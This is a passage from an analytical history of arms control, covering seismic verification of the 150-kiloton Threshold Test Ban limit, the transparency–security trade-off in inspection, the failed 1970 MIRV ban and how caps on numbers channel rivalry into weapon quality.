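Accounts differ on how the two governments chose the 150-kiloton limit. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. In an account recorded in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Kissinger's former deputy William Hyland remembered that the American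 military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit.

Van der Vink and Paine think that verification had little influence on the choice of a 150-kiloton limit, since seismic stations abroad could easily have monitored all three lower thresholds. The 150-kiloton limit disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site, while large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas. The limit took effect only in the spring of 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads. American tests in that period included prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield.

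The two governments intended to rely mainly on seismology to check compliance. Seismologists first measure the P waves, the fastest waves to travel through the body of the Earth, at many stations. They calculate a magnitude from the height of the recorded wave, its period, and a correction for distance. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

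*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend on the geology of the test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so a Soviet explosion produces a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield.

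*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) and the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) each give constants for both sites. The last two columns below show the results of applying them to a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| Source of constants | Semipalatinsk | Nevada | Magnitude of the Soviet test | Its yield if read with the Nevada constants |
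|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalturin and colleagues | 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 6.08 | About 467 kilotons |
| National Academies | 4.45 + 0.77 log *Y* | 3.87 + 0.86 log *Y* | 6.13 | About 420 kilotons |

For the first row, the logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the Soviet magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who assumed Nevada rock would subtract 3.92 from 6.08, divide by 0.81 and get 2.67, which is the logarithm of about 467. A test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore appear to be about three times as large. With the same constants, every Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit.

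The conversion also magnifies small errors because *b* is less than one. An error of 0.1 in the Soviet magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent. A slightly wrong constant shifts the estimate for every test at the site, whereas miscounting one silo changes the total by only one.

### Accusations and a joint experiment

American officials knew about the geological difference long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. To find the right correction for Soviet sites, Washington needed data from Soviet tests of known yield. The protocol to the 1974 treaty required the two sides to exchange such data, including the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct area, but only once they had ratified the treaty. Without the data, some senators doubted that the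 United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and they hesitated to approve the treaty. This delayed ratification and so kept Washington from getting the data until June 1988.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, while the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) described Soviet violations as a fact. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defence analyst, disagreed in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987). They argued that analysts had overestimated Soviet yields, and so made incorrect claims of cheating, because they had not properly allowed for the difference between the US and Soviet test sites.

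Van der Vink and Paine report that even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. Measurement error alone would produce such results, because if a state tests repeatedly at exactly the limit, about half of the unbiased estimates will fall above it. All the Soviet tests lay within the scatter that seismologists would expect, at 90 per cent confidence, from yields of 150 kilotons or less.

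It was still unclear whether seismic estimates of yield were good enough. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported the case against relying on them and described the American alternative, a hydrodynamic method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. This method requires technicians at the rival's test site.

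In 1988 each superpower let the other's scientists take such measurements at its own site. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, by Sykes and Ekstrom, estimates the yield of the Soviet explosion of 14 September from seismic data at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site results. The comparison was a fair test of seismology because they used calibration curves that existed before the experiment. They calculated that about two-thirds of seismic estimates would fall within a factor of 1.28 of the true yield. At that precision, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would give a reading above 192 kilotons about one time in six.

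With uncertainty of that size, a state testing at 180 kilotons would often appear to comply, and critics who wanted proof of every small breach could not get it. Schelling and Halperin's circle had proposed a looser standard, that a rival must detect militarily significant violations in time. It is hard to see what an extra 30 kilotons would have gained the Soviet Union by that standard. The drafters of 1974 had already accepted one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

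The Senate Intelligence Committee records that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, which added on-site measurement to seismology. The Senate consented in September, and the treaty entered into force in December, sixteen years after it was signed. Later evidence has supported the seismologists. A presentation to the Seismological Society of America, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), reported that a refined formula for Semipalatinsk closely fitted the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

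Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute was mostly political, and that officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured ending tests, so their reading of officials' motives deserves some caution. But Finkelstein had made a similar point in 1962, suggesting that governments unwilling to bargain over what to limit might prefer to quarrel over inspection. A limit on quality is easier to quarrel over than a count of silos, because evidence about quality usually has a margin of error.

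### Transparency against security

Verifying the Threshold Treaty eventually put Americans and Soviets at each other's test sites. Many governments refuse that kind of access even when they intend to keep an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this refusal as the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is costly, so rivals should prefer a bargain that gives the same result without the expense. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why they do not reach one, because a state could prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war.

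In their model, state B may arm, and state A may watch B, bargain with it, or take a costly step such as attacking B or building up its own forces. In each period B can seek a new weapon at a cost *k*, and succeeds with probability λ. If B fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. Under a deal, B refrains from arming in return for better terms, and loses those terms if A catches it trying to arm.

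Without inspectors, a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

The left side is what B risks losing. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding war or an arms race, and the bracket is the chance that A discovers the cheating, either because the weapon appears or because A detects the work. The right side is what B hopes to gain, where *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished by A. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future.

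Suppose, in an invented example, that δ is 0.95, so the total value of peace to be shared between the two sides is 20. A war now would leave A with 12 and B with 5, and destroy 3. A newly armed B would get 14 from a war, so *G* is 9, and each attempt costs 0.2. The faster B can produce a decisive improvement, the more closely A must watch. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, A must be able to detect about 14 per cent of failed attempts per period. If it succeeds one time in five, A needs to detect about 41 per cent.

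If A cannot reach the required level from outside, B must admit inspectors, and whatever they learn about B's defences improves A's prospects in a war. With the one-in-ten figure, the deal holds as long as inspection raises A's expected value from war from 12 to no more than about 14.3. Beyond that, no division of the stakes would keep both sides in the agreement, because either A would do better to exploit what it had learned or B would do better to shut out the inspectors and arm. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too revealing for the other, no deal is possible. If inspectors learned nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

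Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq after the 1991 war, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

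Between the world wars, the great powers could check one another's warships through spies and newspapers, and they agreed to naval limits without inspection. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because countries could quickly call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. France wanted inspection, but Britain refused it, partly because it would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

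Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War talks about the same kinds of weapon at different times. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead allowed more limited inspections, including continuous monitoring at one production plant. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

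### Does the trade-off favour numbers?

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why arms control agreements are rare, and their cases mostly compare talks that succeeded with talks that failed. They treat accuracy, range, tonnage and quantity alike as things that states might limit, and they expect states to agree on limits that outsiders can check safely. They did not test whether limits on quality do worse than limits on numbers.

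On this view, numbers are not inherently easier to control than qualities, and the interwar evidence supports that. In 1932 the British Admiralty judged inspection unnecessary for "numbers of ships or the size of guns carried". The naval treaties limited gun size, which is a quality, while the powers could not agree to limit the numerical strength of air forces.

The trade-off still helps to explain why so many improvements escaped control. An inspector counting missiles needs to confirm only that each one exists, but checking accuracy or warhead design requires examining what the owner most wants to hide. Perry doubted that Americans would have let Soviet inspectors go from silo to silo, lifting the nose cones and studying the fittings inside. Under such a limit, every gain in transparency greatly reduces security. The exceptions are qualities that show on the outside, such as a gun's bore,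 or that a device can confirm without revealing anything else, as the sensor did in 1987.

The model assumes that A may miss arming that is happening but never detects arming that is not, which suits numbers better than quality. The Soviet yields are an example of a false alarm, and such errors are to be expected whenever a state operates close to a threshold and its rival has to estimate the result. A deal that collapsed at the first apparent violation would not last long under those conditions.

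Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents can block agreements because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy those opponents. The history of the Threshold Treaty does not fit this argument well, because the Bush administration still opposed tighter limits on testing after the Soviet Union accepted on-site measurement.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian relatives

Limits on some technologies require more monitoring and also let inspectors learn more by accident. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) covers 24 military technologies and 29 episodes in their history, and considers two features of each technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a limit needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how much inspectors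 would learn by accident.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from about 1970, early satellites | Inspectors needed but tolerable: nuclear materials, chemical weapons |
| Many uses | Inspection risky but often unnecessary: warships, aircraft | Agreement very unlikely: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

Missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets without any treaty. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and weapons, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the weapons stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe credit this separation, as well as better satellites, for the success of SALT I.

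A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to include the civilian Space Shuttle among the banned systems, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban and that inspection would reveal too much. The two countries reached no agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one major treaty covering a technology in the most difficult category, has no adequate means of verification.

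Vaynman and Volpe examined only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that improve other weapons, such as propulsion and stealth. Many advances in quality come from these sources. They note that most of the excluded technologies have many uses and are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and that no international agreement limits them. They warn that including these technologies would have strengthened the result too easily, because states may have little to gain from limiting them.

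### Why some agreements admit inspectors

Technology cannot be the whole explanation, because states have handled the same weapon differently at different times. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some provide for intrusive inspection while others rely on the parties' own reports. She argues that political upheaval in one state, such as a change of leader or serious unrest, makes its rival less sure what that state will do next. Rivals who had been confident of each other's restraint hedge by writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring. Rivals who had expected cheating now see some chance of cooperation, and take the risk if inspection is strict enough to protect them.

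The talks on intermediate-range missiles followed the second path. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers asked him how much verification to demand. They were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep an agreement. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections for signs of what Reagan might now accept. Vaynman argues that these doubts probably helped the two governments reach agreement, because each had reason to think the other might have changed but wasn't ready to rely on that without inspection.

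## Why rivals rarely agree to stop improving weapons

Even if two governments can define a limit on quality and verify compliance, they must also want the same limit at the same time. Each must also win over its own armed forces and, in a democracy, its legislature. In 1970 the superpowers had a chance to ban MIRVs before either had deployed any, but the attempt failed, mainly because they did not want the same ban.

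### Equal numbers and unlike qualities

Rivals who count weapons can agree on equal numbers, which are much easier to defend at home than unequal ones. The SALT I freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how President Nixon's officials tried to justify the gap. Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan that because of MIRVs, American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, thought few voters would follow such reasoning and most would ask why the United States had fewer launchers. The Senate approved the agreement but added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson that the next treaty must set equal limits.

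Haig was proposing an exchange rate between launchers and warheads, but there is no generally accepted rate. In a hypothetical example, state A has 1,000 missiles, each with three small warheads and one tonne of throw-weight. State B has 1,500 missiles, each with one large warhead and three tonnes of throw-weight. A leads by two to one in warheads, while B leads by three to two in missiles and by four and a half to one in throw-weight. Each government can therefore claim to be behind and ask for compensation. Any rate they agreed on would go out of date as accuracy improved, because a more accurate warhead can destroy the same target with less explosive power.

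In March 1974 Kissinger proposed a trade of this kind, in which the Soviet Union would keep more launchers overall and the United States would have more with MIRVs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, insisted on equal MIRV limits. That November he and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok on 2,400 launchers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Talks on missile defence had also moved from an unequal proposal to equal limits. In January 1971 Kissinger suggested that Moscow keep the defences around its capital while the United States built three sites to protect its missiles, but the ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites.

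### Leaders, laggards and weapons that do not exist yet

A freeze on quality requires the leader to give up an advantage it has paid for, or the country behind to accept that it will never catch up. Coe and Vaynman think the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed because satellites could not yet verify it. According to Kieninger, the Soviet Union rejected it because it was behind and the freeze would have preserved American superiority. This case alone cannot show which explanation is right, since it fits both. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, traces the same resistance back to 1946, when the United States proposed to keep its atomic bombs for the time being while every other country renounced them. He writes that the Soviet Union accepted a partial test ban in 1963 only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing.

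A leader may still prefer a ban if it expects to lose its lead and then face the same weapon. Suppose that a new weapon is worth *g* a year to the leader while only the leader has it. Once both sides have it, the leader is worse off by *c* a year than if neither did. If the lead lasts *T* years and the government discounts each later year by a factor δ, it should prefer a ban when

*c*δ*ᵀ* > *g*(1 − δ*ᵀ*), or δ*ᵀ* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

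If *g* and *c* are equal and δ is 0.9, a ban is better when the lead would last less than about six and a half years. If the government cares less about the future, so that δ is 0.8, the lead would have to last less than about three years for a ban to be better. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on *T*, which the leader has to guess.

American officials misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would deploy MIRVs. In December 1970 the General Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers on arms control chaired by the lawyer John McCloy, wrote to Nixon citing an agreed intelligence judgement that a new Soviet warhead might be ready to deploy within a year (National Security Archive, 1970). Nixon and Kissinger made the opposite mistake and, according to Kieninger, expected the Soviet programme to move more slowly than it did. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs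 in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

The advisers also did not know how accurate the weapon would become. They expected the first Soviet version to be too inaccurate to threaten missile silos, but thought a better one might do so by the end of 1972. Governments had to decide whether to ban the weapon before they knew whether it would be accurate enough to give an advantage to whichever side fired first.

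The political scientist Harry Gelber, in *Technical Innovation and Arms Control* (1974), thought that restraints on quality were a major difficulty in moving from SALT I's rough numerical ceilings to a second agreement. Each superpower was under pressure to improve its weapons and feared a breakthrough that would make its own forces ineffective. Each also had to hedge against the chance that the other would design around whatever they agreed, as the Soviet Union was then doing with the SS-19.

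The last of these means that an agreement can be a reason for more research. A government that has promised not to deploy a weapon wants to know how quickly it could do so if the other side broke the agreement. It cannot safely wait and copy, because, as Gelber notes, hardware and blueprints cannot replace know-how and personal contact. A disbanded team of engineers is also slow to rebuild.

The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, from a June 1972 White House tape, records this reasoning. William Rogers doubted that Congress would pay for the site that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to build to defend Washington, but he thought the best argument for building it was the technology. The Russians would go ahead with theirs, he said, and "if we're out of the business, entirely, we'll fall behind."

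Gelber also collected figures that worried Washington. Between 1963 and 1971 American spending on research and development of all kinds fell from 2.9 to 2.6 per cent of national product, while Soviet spending rose from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent of a much smaller economy. John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1972 that the Soviet Union was putting more effort into technology and that the United States would eventually have to spend more to keep its lead. Foster was defending his own budget, and a share of national product is a poor measure of what laboratories achieve. Gelber thought the idea of a Soviet-American arms race dangerously oversimplified at best. Hedging does not require an arms race, since a government that knows nothing about its rival's research still has a reason to continue its own.

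### The MIRV ban that failed in 1970

President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in 1965. His administration justified it as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to multiply firepower. State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons in 1967, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any ban without on-site inspection. The United States carried out its first flight test on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks that might have considered a ban did not open for more than a year.

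By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the SALT delegation, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", building no more launchers and deploying neither MIRVs nor missile defences. He thought the Soviet Union might accept only a suspension of MIRV tests as a fair return for halting its missile construction. His agency had calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos. Nixon forbade him to propose the plan.

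In March 1970 Nixon asked for four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. The American delegation did offer a ban when talks opened in Vienna in April, and the Soviet side responded by proposing its own ban.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Free |
| Production | Free | Banned |
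| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |
| What its author would keep | A partly tested design and the right to build and store it | The chance to catch up by testing |

The American offer would have let the United States keep producing a weapon it had been testing for almost two years, so it could have deployed the weapon quickly if the agreement broke down. The Soviet Union had tested nothing comparable and could not have begun testing under the offer.

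The Soviet offer had the opposite effect. The United States could not have manufactured its design, while Soviet engineers could have gone on testing until they had one as good. A production ban is also very hard to verify from outside. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, defended the ban by denying that multiple warheads made deterrence more effective, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973). He argued that submarines could retaliate and that early warning might allow a state to launch its missiles before an attack reached their silos.

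Soviet negotiators also refused on-site inspection, which they saw as a way to open nuclear facilities to foreign spies, according to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*. This was the transparency–security trade-off again, but inspection may not have been needed to verify a MIRV ban. A state cannot rely on a MIRV it has never tested, and outsiders can see the tests. McCloy's committee told Nixon that inspectors would add very little to American confidence that the Soviet Union was complying with a ban.

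In December 1970, McCloy's committee proposed combining the two offers into a ban on testing, production and deployment, with no inspectors. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to the American offer, and that Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials later told him their government would have accepted a test ban, even though only the United States had tested a MIRV.

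Kissinger doubted it. He replied to McCloy that the Soviet side had revived its proposal in a low-key way and that its delegates had been "extremely coy" when the Americans questioned them. Kieninger thinks a ban was possible earlier, but that the Soviet Union could no longer accept a ban on tests alone once the United States had completed its own tests in the summer of 1970. The officials' later recollection is second-hand, and nobody proposed the combined ban to the Soviet leadership, so it is unknown whether they would have signed it.

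The evidence about American motives is better. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress while making sure that Moscow would refuse. In 1969 Kissinger had called signs of a Soviet MIRV programme a "massive problem", because they strengthened the case for a ban he wanted to avoid. Nixon described MIRVs as the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line". Kieninger relies on American records and is openly critical of both men, but these remarks come from their own telephone calls. The Joint Chiefs objected to a moratorium because it meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty.

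The United States began deploying Minuteman missiles with three warheads each in June 1970, two months after the offers in Vienna. Once the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs, both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking the SALT I limits on launchers.

The positions then reversed. In March 1973 Kissinger said privately that it would do the United States no good if both sides had equally good MIRVs, since "that just makes it a first strike world again". Two months later he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles for as long as the Interim Agreement lasted, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev flatly rejected the idea, and Kissinger admitted to a colleague that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it.

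The Soviet Union also chose its proposed restraints carefully. According to *Memorandum From William Hyland of the National Security Council Staff*, Moscow's April 1973 proposal included restraints on modernization and bans on new types of strategic weapon, but did not specifically mention MIRVs. The bans would have covered the bomber and submarine that the United States was developing, while Soviet engineers were preparing their first MIRV tests.

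### The price at home

The American armed forces asked for new weapons in return for supporting SALT I. On 6 June 1972, eleven days after the signing, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund new offensive weapons, chiefly the B-1 bomber and the missile submarine later called Trident. According to a contemporary critique of SALT I reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the Joint Chiefs took the same position and also wanted a vigorous research programme.

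Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972, confirmed the bargain in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979). He recalled that the imbalance in the agreement had deeply concerned him, but he supported it because Nixon had firmly committed himself to modernizing American forces with the Trident, the MX missile, the cruise missile, the B-1 and advanced research. Moorer was speaking during the national debate over SALT II, when he had reason to stress what the government had promised. But Laird's statement dates from the time of the agreement, and on a tape made before the signing, Kissinger tells Laird that "we must have an agreement that preserves the ULMS".

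Nixon disliked Laird's public threat. He told Rogers that he supported the weapons but that linking them to ratification would start a fight with senators who wanted to cut defence spending. Rogers saw a risk that Jackson, on the other side of the debate, might delay approval until he knew what the defence budget would contain. They agreed to say that the treaties and the weapons should each be judged on their own merits. Some of the programmes would probably have gone ahead without SALT, so it is hard to say how much the agreement added to them.

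Some demands brought no benefit. Laird and the Joint Chiefs had insisted on the right to build a missile defence site around Washington, and Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would pay for it. By June 1972 Kissinger was calling this demand a major mistake, because he thought the United States could have kept a second site to defend its missiles instead. The administration still asked Congress for the Washington site, partly because Nixon thought that failing to build it would send Moscow the wrong signal.

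These demands help to explain why caps on numbers win support more easily than limits on quality. A president who accepts a cap on launchers can still offer the navy a better submarine. If he agrees to stop improving weapons, he gives up what his military leaders would ask for in return, and must win them over some other way or overrule them. He may also need their public support. The next SALT agreement was to be a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to the Defense Department's official history, Nixon let Jackson choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs in those talks.

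### Did Washington choose numbers in order to compete?

Maurer argues that American leaders used arms control to limit the Soviet Union's strengths and then competed in technology, where the United States was stronger. The United States could no longer build more missiles than the Soviet Union, but it led in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing. A cap on launchers let it improve accuracy and add warheads while preventing Moscow from responding with more missiles. Maurer quotes Laird telling Nixon in private that the United States could stay ahead under SALT I at a small price, because its technology "far outstrips the Soviet Union".

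Kissinger made the same argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1972, when he said the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. The administration's briefing notes for the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), describe the agreement as stopping some Soviet programmes while American work on MIRVs and ULMS continued. Officials made these statements to win over people who thought the agreement favoured Moscow.

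The opposing view is that Washington could get limits only on numbers. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 ICBMs to around 1,500 during the talks, while the United States had added no missiles since 1967. On the June 1972 tape, Nixon said that the United States "didn't have any cards to play with" in offensive weapons. It had no programme to build more missiles, and Congress would not have paid for one. The Senate had approved missile defence by a single vote. A cap on launchers therefore prevented nothing the United States would otherwise have built. Nixon added that the deal was no better for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

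The two views are compatible on launchers, because a state that cannot afford a race in numbers has good reason to cap them and compete elsewhere. They differ on whether Washington would have accepted a limit on quality if one had been available. The handling of the MIRV offer supports Maurer. Nixon and Kissinger repeatedly turned down chances to explore a wider ban, even though their own arms control agency, part of the State Department and McCloy's committee favoured one. But the United States was alone in deploying MIRVs for only about four years, and Kissinger was trying to restrict Soviet MIRVs before any had entered service. Maurer also explains American aims better than Soviet ones. Moscow accepted the same caps and then built its own MIRVs, which the caps allowed.

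Maurer's later examples suggest that American officials did not favour limiting numbers for its own sake. START I, the 1991 treaty, required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy ICBMs and reduce its throw-weight by almost half, but required no similar cuts by the United States. Throw-weight is a quality, and Washington wanted to limit it because the Soviet Union had more of it. In 1972 Washington had worried most about the number of missiles the Soviet Union was building.

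### Do rivals limit only what they value least?

Sceptics argue that hostile states will never bargain away anything important. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for a think tank long critical of arms control, Dodge (2026) argues that adversaries use negotiations to restrain the American weapons that trouble them most and to leave room for their own. Keith Payne writes in the foreword that such states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Huntington had made the milder observation that agreements had a better chance once the weapons no longer seemed decisive.

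The record of 1970 supports the sceptics on the main point, but not their contrast between a trusting United States and a calculating opponent. American officials protected MIRVs, Trident and the B-1 as carefully as Soviet officials protected their missile programmes. Dodge also wrongly says that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence. Laird told the Senate in 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue" such research.

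The claim is also difficult to test, because anyone can say after the fact that a state did not value a weapon it gave up. The Soviet Union gave up the SS-20 in 1987, though it had deployed the missile only in the 1970s. In 1991 it agreed to dismantle half of its heavy ICBMs, the missiles American planners feared most. Both agreements came when relations were improving. Payne's argument allows for this, since he writes that when hostility eases, so does the drive for arms, and agreements become possible. In Vaynman's account of the 1987 talks, it was enough for each government to suspect that the other might have changed.

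## How caps on numbers move rivalry into better weapons

A government that has reached its cap on a weapon still has the engineers, factories and money that would have produced more of it, and still faces the rival that made it want more. Some of those resources go into whatever the agreement still allows. Huntington expected a cap on numbers to channel them into quality, but they can also go into larger numbers of some other weapon. Some improvements made under a cap would have come without one, so better weapons appearing after a treaty do not prove that the treaty produced them.

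### What better weapons are worth under a cap

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. Let side A have *A* units, each of which destroys enemy units at rate *a*, and let *B* and *b* be the same for side B. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on the number and quality of the enemy's:

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

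It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of numbers wins. This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose a treaty makes a navy cut its ships by 20 per cent. If its strength is proportional to the square of the number of ships, that strength falls to 0.8², or 64 per cent of the old level. Restoring it would take a 56 per cent gain in the quality of each ship (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Eight ships fighting ten of equal quality would lose, and six of the ten would survive (√(100 − 64) = 6). If the eight were 56 per cent better, the battle would be a draw.

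Quality is therefore an expensive substitute for numbers, at least in this kind of battle. But if a treaty holds both navies to the same number of ships, only a difference in quality can give either an advantage. A navy whose ships are 56 per cent better then has the same advantage that 25 per cent more ships would have given it before the treaty (1.25² = 1.56). Gaining the advantage this way may cost more, but the treaty forbids building the extra ships.

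Whether a government pays for better weapons after a cap on numbers depends on what happens to the defence budget. Suppose, in an invented example, that quality rises in proportion to the money spent on it. Under the square law, the best use of a fixed budget is to spend two-thirds on numbers and one-third on quality. If a treaty then cuts numbers by 20 per cent and the budget stays the same, spending on quality can rise by 40 per cent. Strength falls to about 90 per cent of its old level (0.64 × 1.4), instead of 64 per cent with no extra spending on quality, and a budget about 5 per cent larger would restore it completely. If the legislature takes back all the savings, spending on quality does not rise. In this example, money moves into quality only if the defence budget keeps some of the savings, so the promises that armed forces extract for supporting a treaty help to bring about the shift.

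The square law suits ships and tanks better than nuclear missiles, which would not fight one another in this way. For a missile aimed at a silo, the usual measure is the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead destroys its target:

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*LR*/CEP)²)

*LR* is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. If it equals the circular error probable (CEP), half the warheads land close enough and *P* is 50 per cent. A warhead with a 30 per cent chance of destroying the silo has a lethal radius about 0.72 times its CEP. Halving the CEP doubles *LR*/CEP and multiplies the exponent by four. The chance of failure falls from 0.7 to 0.7⁴, or 0.24, and *P* rises to 76 per cent.

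Without the better guidance, the owner would have needed to fire four warheads at each silo to get the same result. Raising the yield would also work, but it would have to be eight times as large, because lethal radius grows only with roughly the cube root of yield. MIRVs multiply the gain again. A missile with one warhead of the old kind destroys 0.3 silos on average, while a missile with three warheads of the new kind, aimed at different silos, destroys about 2.3. Under a treaty that counts launchers, the total would not change. Real gains are smaller because some missiles fail and because errors may not scatter evenly around the aim point, as the formula assumes. MIRVs also usually require smaller warheads, which have a smaller lethal radius.

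### Cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes Hedley Bull's 1971 paper on the naval treaties as a precedent for SALT. Within two years, Bull wrote, every signatory was laying down cruisers "up to the maximum treaty limits". Cruiser competition caused serious friction between Britain and the United States between 1927 and 1929. Bull thought the treaty had also channelled rivalry into destroyers and submarines.

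Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, reached the same conclusion in a 2021 paper for the Washington think tank CSBA. He attributed the gap to the navies' belief that the battleship was the decisive weapon at sea. The negotiators concentrated on battleships, left out smaller warships and took little account of submarines and air power.

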